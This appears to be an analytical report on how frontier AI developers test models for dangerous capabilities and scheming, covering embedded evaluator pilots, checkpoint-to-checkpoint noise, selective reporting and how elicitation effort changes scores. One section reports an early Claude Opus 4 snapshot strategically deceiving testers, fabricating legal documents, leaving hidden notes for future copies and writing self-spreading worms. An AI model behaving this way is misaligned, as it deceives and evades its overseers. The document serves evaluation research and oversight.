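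OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four organisations that would take part. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months. The team wants to find out whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, whether tests can provoke this, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect it in the models' reasoning. These questions correspond to four claims that developers must be able to make with confidence to continue safely, according to Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026).

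Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of organisations but objected that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. The terms support this objection. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak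 to other employees.

The scope of the pilot was still in dispute in early December. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quoted Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complaining that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, said this mischaracterised the initial access the company had intended to give, and the two sides were still talking. Nightingale's researchers thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026). Four months is longer than any access period developers have disclosed for testing before a release. But if Meinke is right about the scope, the extra time will not help Apollo answer its question about internal use.

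### Dates in California law and the White House Accord

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026 and sets a reporting schedule that does not depend on releases. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify in writing, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage these risks, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

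Three months is at the short end of the interval Anthropic has set for its own risk reports. However, the law exempts these summaries from public-records requests. It also does not specify which checkpoint a developer must test or how hard staff must try to elicit the model's abilities, so the state could receive a summary that is on time but describes a weak assessment.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), which says "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. On 3 December, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline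 for external auditor* (2026). The same article reports that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. None of these dates is a deadline for an auditor to examine a particular model.

OpenAI presented its embedded assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz found that plausible, but took the company's failure to mention Altman's earlier pledge as a sign that it was retreating from that pledge.

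### From control over timing to control over access

| Arrangement | Timing | What the company can restrict |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies | One window for all, 16 February to 16 March 2026 | Publication of its private information |
| METR's assessment at Anthropic | October 2026 | Publication of its private information |
| Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI | Four months | Scope, contact with staff, and publication of confidential evidence |
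| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Requests for more access, choice of evaluators, and publication of all results on internal-only models |
| SB 53 | Every three months, or the developer's own reasonable schedule | Choice of model version and test methods |

Only METR's first pilot clearly took the choice of date away from individual companies. OpenAI and the evaluators agreed on the length of each embedded pilot, so OpenAI kept a say in the timing as well as in what the evaluators could examine. Periodic assessment can therefore reduce a developer's control over timing, but the developer's control over access then matters more, because evaluators who arrive on a fixed date still see only what the company shows them.

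Transluce's terms also make publication depend on release. Its staff will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can publish results only on released models. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on a warning about an unreleased model even though Transluce could not publish it.

Even so, readers can more easily find out about a restriction on access than about a convenient stopping date. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research has negotiated a similar right to explain its limits. Readers who learn that evaluators saw only part of one training run can give their conclusion less weight. Larch's original card omitted the reason staff had stopped at 18, so its readers could not make that adjustment.

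Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that better access would be enough. Companies do not yet make structured, standard claims about the risk of losing control that outsiders could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring that risk. Even evaluators with full access would have to rely heavily on judgement, and the public would have to trust them. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public, and what happened at Anthropic in October was far from that. The problem is less severe for dangerous-capability tests, because a second evaluator with the same tasks and checkpoint could check a score such as 18 out of 40.

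METR's planned work at OpenAI comes closer to a reasonable division of control. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, METR will assess the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, with access to relevant checkpoints and records of the model's behaviour during training. OpenAI chose the run and agreed the limits of access, but within those limits METR sets its own priorities and decides which experiments to repeat. A company would struggle to steer such an assessment towards a favourable checkpoint, provided METR can see the full list of checkpoints and decide for itself which are relevant.

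## How much results differ from one checkpoint to another

Evaluators need a full list of checkpoints only if scores differ between them. A developer can report results from a near-final checkpoint without misleading anyone if it performs almost exactly like the released model, but readers learn little about the released model from those results if the two can differ by ten points. OpenAI's release of its reasoning model o1 in December 2024 gave the public an early reason to worry about such differences.

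### o1 and its near-final checkpoint

OpenAI released o1-preview, a first version of o1, in September 2024. In the system card for o1-preview, OpenAI (2024) warned that exact numbers for the production model might "vary slightly" with system updates and final parameters. The full o1 followed on 5 December with its own card, and readers soon noticed that it scored below o1-preview on some tests. The analyst Dylan Patel guessed that OpenAI had weakened the model to make it more usable.

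An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon replied that the company had not run some of these benchmarks on the release version, and that the preparedness tests, which look for dangerous capabilities, had used "an earlier checkpoint that does not follow instructions as well". Roon wrote that the released o1 was better than the preview in every meaningful way, and was unsure why OpenAI had not communicated this better. When asked why the company did not test the current version and revise the card, Roon answered that rapid progress meant writing more of these cards, and that preparedness tests are meant to certify that a model is not dangerous rather than to show off its abilities.

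Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, criticized OpenAI about a week later in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. On the day it released o1, OpenAI had published a system card labelled "o1" with results from a substantially weaker model. Mowshowitz did not think o1 was likely to be dangerous, and would have been surprised if it belonged in OpenAI's High category, but worried that OpenAI could one day make the same mistakes and put a High model in the Medium category. Mowshowitz sent OpenAI a draft and asked which results described the released model, but had received no substantive answer two days later.

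The card OpenAI now distributes is clearer and names two checkpoints, o1-near-final-checkpoint and o1-dec5-release. OpenAI ran the preparedness tests and the external red-teaming on the first. It ran its tests of refusals, jailbreaks and hallucinations on the second, so Mowshowitz was wrong to assume that these too described the weaker version. OpenAI makes the argument from equivalence, explaining that the two share a base model, that the second is better at following formats and instructions, and that the company judged that the earlier results still applied.

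The weak point is that the improvement OpenAI describes, better instruction-following, could raise scores on many tests of dangerous capabilities even if the gain is modest and adds no knowledge of viruses or software flaws. These tests require a model to call tools correctly, keep to a format and carry out a long list of steps. If a model knows how to break into a server but garbles its commands, it fails the task and the developer records a lack of ability.

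OpenAI did not publish preparedness scores for both checkpoints, so outsiders cannot tell how large the gain was. Roon's defence suggests a minimum. If the released o1 was better than o1-preview at everything that mattered, and the tested checkpoint scored lower than o1-preview on some benchmarks, the released model must have differed from the tested one by more than that shortfall, unless chance or a fault in the tests produced it. Roon also misunderstands the purpose of the tests. To certify that a model is not dangerous, a developer needs a score that the released model is unlikely to exceed, and the released model will probably exceed the score of a weaker checkpoint.

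### What later cards state

Developers have since become more open about the versions they test, but they have not stopped relying on earlier ones.

| Model | Tests on an earlier version | Comparison with the released version |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | External red-teaming, on various snapshots | OpenAI reran the testers' jailbreaks on o1-preview |
| o1 (December 2024) | Preparedness tests, external red-teaming | OpenAI judged the earlier results applicable |
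| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Apollo Research's tests | Anthropic ran similar scenarios of its own |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | Trial in which novices planned a bioweapon | None; Anthropic thought the earlier version was probably less capable |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Expert red-teaming, two trials of how much the model helped people, automated CB-1 tests | None; Anthropic expected broadly similar capabilities |
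| Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | Most human red-teaming, several CB-1 scores | Anthropic calls the earlier version "representative" |

The card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 gives the fullest account of how snapshots differ. Anthropic tested several snapshots of each model, with and without safety training, and generally repeated every evaluation on each. Some snapshots did better on weapons tests and others on cyber or autonomy tests, so the last snapshot was not always the strongest. Anthropic compiled the scores from all snapshots when deciding on safeguards. For one of its two long virology tasks, it also published the best result from several snapshots. The combined results may overstate what any single snapshot can do, but that is a reasonable error when the main concern is missing a danger.

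The same card reports that the final, released models scored higher on the other virology task than the earlier helpful-only versions. Later training may have added ability, or the helpful-only training may have removed some. Either way, testing only a helpful-only version would have understated the released model's score on this task.

That result makes a footnote in the Mythos 5 card more important. In it, Anthropic discloses that it did not directly compare the final model with an earlier helpful-only version, which it had used for expert red-teaming, automated CB-1 tests and two trials of how much the model helped people with weapons-related work. The omission matters little for CB-1, because Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached that threshold anyway. It matters more for CB-2, because both trials bear on that threshold and Anthropic called its finding that the model fell short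 of it "much less clear and obvious" than for earlier models. In one trial, five teams of three tried to construct catastrophic biological scenarios. In the other, seven chemists with the model and three with only the internet worked on novel chemical agents. A separate exercise, in which six biologists developed resistance strategies, did use the final model.

Anthropic could have checked its expectation with fairly little work by running the automated CB-2 tests on the earlier version, as it did on the final one. These tests did not provoke refusals, so the comparison would have given one estimate of the gap that refusals did not distort. STREAM awards its full point for such an estimate. A direct comparison on virology questions would be hard to interpret, since the final model might score lower only because it refuses.

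The card for Mythos 5.1 is less consistent. In the summary of its risk evaluations, Anthropic says it ran all of them on the final snapshot. A few pages later, it says that several scores come from an earlier, helpful-only snapshot, and that red-teaming participants generally used that version too. This looks like a drafting slip, but someone who read only the summary would be misled about most of the biology results. Anthropic also doesn't explain in those passages how it established that the earlier snapshot was representative.

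Scores in OpenAI's recent cards are also hard to compare because the company keeps changing models after it releases them. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI notes that its figures for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those it first published. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) carries a similar note. If two cards give different scores for GPT-5.5, OpenAI may have tested different versions of the model or changed the test, since it also revises its graders and datasets. Mistakes can change scores too. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI corrected the model's results on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the test.

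### The snapshot that Apollo Research advised against deploying

The widest gap between versions in any of these cards is in a model's behaviour rather than its skill. Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that the snapshot deceived strategically more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied, and sometimes kept up the deception when questioned. In some runs it fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading worms, though Apollo thought none of these attempts would have worked in practice. Apollo did not believe the snapshot could cause catastrophic harm, but advised Anthropic not to deploy it "either internally or externally".

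Anthropic had seen similar behavior in its own tests and attributed most of it to the early snapshots obeying harmful system prompts. Most of Apollo's scenarios used prompts that told the model to pursue a goal at any cost. While investigating, staff found they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. They restored it and made several other changes to the training.

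The changes had a large effect. In one of Anthropic's tests, a system prompt told the model to run a medical advice app that sold sham products. Early snapshots almost always complied with prompts like this, while the final model complied about as rarely as previous Claude models. The difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance, and Anthropic knew which changes had preceded it.

Nobody repeated Apollo's tests on the final model, however. Anthropic concluded from similar scenarios in its own automated audits that the released Opus 4 behaved roughly like its other models in such situations. That may well be right, but readers had to weigh an outside evaluator's alarming finding about an earlier version against the developer's reassuring finding from different tests of the released one. Rerunning Apollo's existing scenarios would have taken much less work than the original assessment,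 and a reassuring result would have been far more convincing than Anthropic's own conclusion.

The case also shows that early tests may overstate the final model's bad behaviour but are more likely to understate its dangerous abilities. This is because late training often aims to remove bad behaviour, but usually preserves or adds skill. Apollo's advice was still useful for the early snapshot, because it covered use inside the company when that was the best version staff had.

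### Noise between neighbouring checkpoints

Two checkpoints rarely get the same score, even when nothing important changes in training. Each training step adjusts the weights slightly, which changes some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured this effect in OLMo 2, a family of openly released models with about 1 billion to 32 billion weights. They ran the same benchmarks on the last 30 checkpoints of each model's pretraining, saved 1,000 steps apart.

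Their measure of noise is the relative standard deviation. If the *n* checkpoints score *m*₁ to *m*ₙ, with an average of *m̄*, the noise is

√[ Σ(*m*ᵢ − *m̄*)² / (*n* − 1) ] / *m̄*.

A noise of 4% means that scores typically differ from their average by about 4% of that average, or 2 points for a model that averages 50 out of 100.

| Benchmark | Subject | Noise, smallest model | Noise, largest model |
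|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| ARC Challenge | School science | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | 15.3% | 2.4% |
| HumanEval | Short programs | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| MBPP | Short programs | 25.1% | 4.7% |
| Minerva MATH 500 | Competition mathematics | 53.9% | 8.9% |

Noise was low on multiple-choice knowledge tests and much higher on tasks that required a working program or a correct solution. It was highest when a small model attempted hard problems, because when a model solves very few problems, a few answers can raise or lower its score by a large share. At an average score of 50, the largest model's noise comes to about 2 points on the programming tests and 4.5 on the mathematics test. Many dangerous-capability tests resemble the noisy benchmarks because they use hard, multi-step tasks that the model either completes or does not.

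A developer can't assume that a large test suite will give steady results from one checkpoint to the next. In one of Heineman and colleagues' comparisons, the noisiest benchmark was automatically generated and had more than 30,000 questions, while a sample of just 300 school science questions was steadier.

Staff can get a clearer comparison between checkpoints by measuring how much probability the model gives to the correct answer, instead of counting correct answers. This records small changes that a pass-or-fail score ignores or exaggerates. For a small model on MBPP, the switch raised the ratio of signal (the spread of scores between different models) to noise from 2 to about 42. Developers could use it to compare a near-final checkpoint with the released one on questions with known answers, but it would not suit an open-ended task such as a long network intrusion.

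These figures are only a guide to the likely size of the noise, because they come from pretraining and from models much smaller than those the leading companies sell. The checkpoints in dispute in system cards mostly differ by post-training, where a developer may introduce new data or rewards from one week to the next. Real changes between checkpoints are more likely there, and the noise could be larger or smaller.

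### Telling chance from change

Two checkpoints of Larch, the invented model, can get different scores for several reasons. A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so even a single checkpoint can get different scores if staff test it twice. Scores also fluctuate between neighbouring checkpoints, as they did for OLMo 2. Finally, later training may have made the model more capable.

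Staff can reduce the first kind of variation by making more attempts with the same checkpoint. That doesn't remove the second kind, which comes from changes in the weights. To detect it, they have to test several neighbouring checkpoints and see whether scores go up and down or keep moving in one direction. Suppose scores fluctuate between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between two single checkpoints then has a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points, so a gap of 5 points or more would appear about a quarter of the time with no real change. If staff compare the average of five early checkpoints with the average of five late ones, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 1.9 points, and a gap that large would appear by chance less than 1% of the time.

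This works only if the errors are independent, and checkpoints saved very close together may share errors. Staff also need enough checkpoints to measure the noise, and Larch's developer saved four. Heineman and colleagues calculated that five checkpoints give only a rough estimate of the noise, while an estimate from about 20 is usually within 20% of the figure for all 30.

The choice of tasks also adds uncertainty, but this largely cancels out when both checkpoints are tested on the same ones. If Larch's 40 tasks happen to be easy, they are easy for both checkpoints. Staff should therefore look only at the tasks where the two checkpoints' results differ. Under the fixed schedule, checkpoint C solved 19 tasks and D solved 21. Suppose D solved four that C had failed, and failed two that C had solved. If the checkpoints were equally capable, each of these six differences would be like a coin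 toss, and D would win at least four of them 34% of the time. Two extra tasks are thus very weak evidence that the late training added anything.

This matters less for the safety decision than it seems, though, because D solved more tasks than the threshold of 20 that the developer had set, and people will use D itself, not the average of its neighbours. If a fluctuation in the final steps of training made D slightly better at intrusions, attackers will benefit from it. The average of several checkpoints is useful for finding out whether training is making a model more dangerous, but it is a poor substitute for the score of the version that the developer releases.

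### Reporting the lowest or the highest of several

Noise also lets a developer report a lower score by choosing among checkpoints. If a developer tests five equally capable checkpoints, whose scores follow a normal distribution around the same average with a standard deviation of 3 points, and reports only the lowest score, that score will on average be about 3.5 points too low, although the developer measured it correctly.

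The expected gap is *e*ₙ × σ, where σ is the standard deviation and *e*ₙ depends only on the number of checkpoints. It is the average value of the highest of *n* draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

*e*ₙ = *n* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*x*.

Here φ is the bell curve and Φ(*x*) is the chance that a draw falls below *x*. Because the curve is symmetrical, the expected lowest score is as far below the average as the expected highest score is above it.

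| Checkpoints tested | *e*ₙ | Lowest understates, or highest overstates, the average by | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | – |
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.5 points | 5.1 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 points | 9.2 points |

Going from one checkpoint to three changes the result more than going from three to ten. The effect is proportional to the noise, so on a test with a standard deviation of 1 point, even the lowest score from ten checkpoints would be only 1.5 points too low.

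Companies have already had the chance to select for high scores instead of low ones on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on which of two anonymous chatbot answers people prefer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a handful of companies could test several private variants there and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good, the best score would be about 2 standard deviations above the average from luck alone. Some of Meta's variants were presumably better than others, so part of the best one's advantage would have been real, but a reader who sees only the published score can't tell how much.

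A company gains by reporting its highest score on a leaderboard, but it would gain by reporting its lowest in a report on dangerous capabilities. In either case, readers can't correct for the choice unless they know how many versions the company tested. Singh and colleagues showed that companies could choose which score to report on Chatbot Arena and that some tested many variants. They did not study safety reports, so their findings are not evidence that anyone has picked a low score for a system card.

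Anthropic's rule of collecting scores from every Opus 4 snapshot guards against this but causes some false alarms. Although the highest of five scores is in theory as misleading as the lowest, a high score on tasks that a model can't complete by luck, such as designing a working exploit, means that some version of the model completed them. An attacker who steals the weights may be able to recover that ability with a little fine-tuning. The highest score deserves more suspicion on multiple-choice questions, where guesses can succeed.

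### When a few points matter

Whether an error of 3.5 points matters depends on how far the score is from the threshold. The next table continues the example of five equally capable checkpoints with a standard deviation of 3 points. It assumes that their true average is at or above the threshold, so the model is dangerous.

| True average above the threshold by | Chance that one checkpoint scores below it | Chance that at least one of five does |
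|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 97% |
| 3 points | 16% | 58% |
| 6 points | 2% | 11% |
| 9 points | 0.1% | 0.7% |

A developer that wanted a score below the threshold for a model just over it could almost always find one among five checkpoints. If the model were 9 points over, the developer would almost always fail to find one, and would need a weaker version of the model or a weaker test. The same figures apply in reverse to a developer that counts the highest of the five scores. If its model is really 3 points below the threshold, it has a 58% chance of a false alarm.

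In Anthropic's trial of the Claude 4 models, groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, those who also had Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those who had Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic considered the risk acceptable if people with a model scored no more than 2.8 times as high as those without one, which here means up to 70%. The Sonnet 4 group used an earlier snapshot that was probably weaker than the final one, but the final one would have had to raise the group's score by another 28 points to change the conclusion. Noise between checkpoints is very unlikely to be that large, so Anthropic could reasonably say that it did not expect further testing to change its decision.

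Opus 4 was only 7 points short of the same line. Anthropic reported a margin of 13 points either way on the model's score and the same margin for the group without the model, so the small number of participants probably added more uncertainty than the choice of snapshot did. Anthropic did not claim that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It released the model with the stricter safeguards because it could not rule out the danger, and after that, a few points in either direction no longer affected the decision.

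The choice of checkpoint could have mattered more for Sonnet 4's virology results. Anthropic had decided that a score below 50% would rule out the dangerous capability, a score above 80% would count as evidence for it, and anything between would call for more evaluation. Sonnet 4 scored 55% on the first task. A snapshot that did 6 points worse would have scored 49%, low enough to rule out the capability on that test. A gap that large could easily occur among a few checkpoints whose scores have a standard deviation of 3 points.

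On some tests, a model's score is so far from the baseline that the choice of checkpoint hardly matters. Mythos 5.1 scored more than twice as high as human experts on virology questions with images, so ordinary variation between checkpoints would not bring its score below theirs.

Nobody outside Anthropic can make this calculation for CB-2, because the threshold has no published score. Two of the Mythos 5 trials used an earlier version of the model, and readers can't tell whether a difference of a few points would have changed the conclusion.

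## How much is missed when elicitation stops early

The effort testers put into a single checkpoint can change its score by far more than the few points that often separate neighbouring checkpoints. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw, on the benchmark CyberSecEval 2. Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, and it exploited 71% of them with one attempt at each and 100% with several. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, use this case to argue that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper one.

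That is an extreme example. In a more ordinary evaluation, the amount missed depends partly on which ran out first, the staff's time to improve the tools or the compute the model could use on each task.

### A few days with o1-preview

METR's 2024 work on o1-preview shows how much staff can gain in a few days. METR had about a week with an early version of the model, then only six days with o1-preview itself. According to OpenAI's system card, METR tested it on multi-step tasks in virtual environments. With a basic scaffold, o1-preview did worse than models already on sale. It struggled to use tools and respond to errors, though it seemed better than those models at writing code in one step and at planning.

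Staff then adapted the scaffold to o1-preview's strengths, for example by having the agent choose among several options at each step. The new agent did about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model at the time. The same changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models, so a standard scaffold would have made o1-preview look weaker than competing models.

METR could not confidently put an upper bound on what o1-preview could do, because a little work on the scaffold had improved its results so much and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. It expected more compute per task, or a small amount of fine-tuning, to improve the results further. OpenAI, relying on its own evaluations, rated the model Low for autonomy.

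Like the AI Security Institute, METR (2024) keeps practice tasks separate from scored ones. Staff do their best to fix every important failure on the practice tasks. On the scored tasks, they may fix spurious failures, which come from the set-up, but must leave the real ones. This protects well against inflated scores, but it doesn't determine how long the practice should last, which was the difficulty with o1-preview.

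### Larger token budgets

Developers also limit how long a model may work on each task, often by capping its tokens, the word fragments that it reads and writes. These caps used to matter little, because models soon got stuck and wasted any extra tokens. In March 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that this had changed for hacking tasks. The institute and a security company, Irregular, each ran some of their private tasks with unusually large caps of 50 million tokens per attempt and 1,000 turns, respectively. Recent models productively used 10 to 50 times the usual budget, while older ones gained less.

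Models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. The institute warned that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could put it over a danger threshold.

At the 50-million cap, the average run cost the institute about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. At that average, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,500. A leading developer could easily afford this for every important checkpoint, and some attackers could afford it too.

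*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a larger study that followed in June, tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with ten attempts at each task. Every attempt used the same simple scaffold, which replaced the earlier part of an attempt with a summary when it grew too long for the model's context window. The model could submit up to 999 answers, but the attempt ended if a second model judged three in a row to be equivalent. In half the attempts, the model learned after each answer whether it was right.

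| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
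| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied greatly between models, and FrontierMath had only 12 tasks. The software results are less surprising given that evaluators already use large budgets for those benchmarks. HealthBench is the clearest case where extra tokens were nearly useless, since every model levelled off within the small budget that evaluators normally allow.

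McFadyen and colleagues also analysed earlier hacking tests on an overlapping group of models. All ten models that attempted the institute's shorter tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. But the researchers counted a model as still improving if its score was rising by at least 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens, which is only 0.3 points for the last doubling, so some of the scores may have been nearly flat.

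The institute's *More compute, more capability* (2026) measured the longest hacking tasks that models could complete 80% of the time, with length defined as the time a skilled human would need. The best models could complete tasks of about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes a human 12 hours, according to another of the institute's analyses. The newest models solved nearly all of the longest tasks even with the smaller budget, so the lack of harder tasks also hid part of their ability.

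Evaluations with small token budgets miss a model's ability on long tasks first. The institute found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with the time a human needs, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. If a model fails a long task with a small budget, readers can't tell whether it lacked the skill or the tokens. The problem is worse for newer models, which usually gain more from a large budget. A developer's first test of a new model is often a comparison with an old one at the same small budget, which may therefore underestimate the progress between them.

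These results don't measure how much a biological or chemical evaluation would miss. Extra tokens seem to help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit. A model planning laboratory work has no such check. The flat result on HealthBench fits that explanation, but answering medical questions is a poor proxy for designing a pathogen. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept the scaffold simple, so their figures exclude any gains a skilled team could have made by improving it for a week.

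### Several attempts at one task

Testers can also spend a budget on repeated attempts. Evaluators call the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts pass@*k*. By the formula given earlier, a task that a model solves 5% of the time on each independent attempt has a pass@12 of 46% and a pass@30 of 79%. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, compared companies' 2025 reports and noted that OpenAI's system cards gave pass@12 for hacking tasks, while Anthropic's gave pass@30. Two equally capable models could therefore have received very different scores, and a reader who compared the cards might have thought one was much more dangerous.

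Nobody can tell from the average success rate alone how many more tasks a model would solve with more attempts. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of its single attempts across 100 tasks. If it has a 5% chance on every task, it will solve about 46 of them when given 12 attempts at each. If it always solves five tasks and never solves the other 95, its score will stay at 5% however often it tries. To let readers distinguish these cases, a developer would have to publish the success rate for each task, or at least the score at several values of *k*, the number of attempts per task.

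McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter attempts that used the same total number of tokens. Using ten attempts raised the average success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath, where three of the newer models did worse. The best way to divide a token budget therefore differs between tests, and a developer that tries only one way may miss some of the model's ability.

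A high pass@*k* matters most when an attacker can recognise a success. Someone trying to break into a server finds out at once whether an exploit works, and can discard the failures. METR (2026), in a note on ways to measure ability, cites AlphaCode, a programming system that went from solving almost no problems to solving over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. But someone with a dozen plans for making a pathogen, only one of them correct, would have to test them in the laboratory to find the correct one. In that case, the single-attempt score may be closer to the real danger.

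Extra attempts also don't compensate for testing an earlier checkpoint. OpenAI gave o1-preview 12 attempts at each hacking task. The near-final version solved 26.7% of the high-school-level tasks and 2.5% of the professional ones, while the final version solved 43.0% and 7.3%.

### A score that is still rising

The token studies varied the models' budget but not the staff's. An invented curve can show what early stopping might cost when staff keep improving the tools. Suppose the score rises towards 60% according to

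score = 60 × (1 − e^(−*t*/10)),

where *t* is the number of days spent on elicitation, and the danger threshold is 50%.

| Day testing stops | Score | Daily gain at that point | Gain still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 30% | 3.0 points | 30 points |
| 15 | 47% | 1.3 points | 13 points |
| 18 | 50% | 1.0 point | 10 points |
| 20 | 52% | 0.8 points | 8 points |
| 28 | 56% | 0.4 points | 4 points |

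The score crosses the threshold on about day 18. A team that stops after a week would report a score 20 points below the threshold, which looks like a comfortable margin. A team that stops after 15 days would still report a score below the threshold, but by only 3 points. Outside evaluators have often had less than 15 days with a model.

Readers could tell that elicitation stopped early if the developer published its daily scores. On this curve, the gain still to come is always ten times the current daily gain, so a score of 30% that is rising by 3 points a day suggests a final score near 60%. If the developer publishes only the 30%, readers can't tell whether the model is weak or the test was unfinished. METR thinks a single score is enough when extra spending hardly changes it, but wants measures that account for spending when more of it would still raise the score a lot.

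Larch's fixed schedule would let staff stop once five days of work added no more than one solved task in 40, or 2.5 points. On this curve, that would happen on about day 28, long after the score crossed the threshold. But if the threshold were 58%, the score would not cross it until day 34, so the rule would let staff stop too early. Only the schedule's limit of 20 working days would prevent a false claim, because the score would still be rising then and the developer would have to call the result inconclusive.

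The rule works less well if scores behave as they did in the institute's hacking tests, where each doubling of the budget added about the same amount. If each doubling of effort added 5 points, five days of work would add less than 2.5 points by about day 18, and staff could stop. The score would seem to have levelled off only because each doubling takes twice as long as the last. With more work, it would be 5 points higher by day 36 and 10 points higher by day 72 than on day 18.

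A better rule would be based on the last doubling of effort instead of the last five days. Larch's staff could compare the score after 20 days with the score after 10, and claim that it had levelled off only if the difference was small. McFadyen and colleagues use the same kind of measure for tokens. The drawback is that staff have to double their work to find out whether the first half was enough. The institute hopes to reduce this extra work by forecasting high-budget scores from lower-budget runs, but says that whether this can work is an open question.

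### Stopping when the score looks right

So far, we have assumed that the testers stop at a time unrelated to the score. If they instead watch the results and decide each day whether to continue, chance becomes a second source of error. Statisticians call this optional stopping, and they worked out its effects for clinical trials half a century ago.

Researchers usually test a drug in a way that has a 5% chance of showing an effect if the drug does nothing. That figure assumes that they analyse the data once. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) calculated how fast the chance of a false positive grows if researchers keep looking and stop at the first significant result. Five looks raise it from 5% to 14%.

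With dangerous capabilities, the convenient result is a low score, so the bias runs the other way. Suppose a model's true success rate, with the tools and token budget held fixed, is exactly at the threshold. Staff test it in equal rounds on fresh tasks, average all the results after each round, and stop as soon as the average is below the threshold. One round would put it there half the time. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be high or low, the chance that this happens at least once in *n* rounds is

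1 − (2*n*)! / (*n*!² × 4ⁿ).

| Number of looks | Useless drug appears to work at least once | Model at the threshold appears to be below it at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 2 | 8% | 63% |
| 5 | 14% | 75% |
| 10 | 19% | 82% |
| 50 | 32% | 92% |

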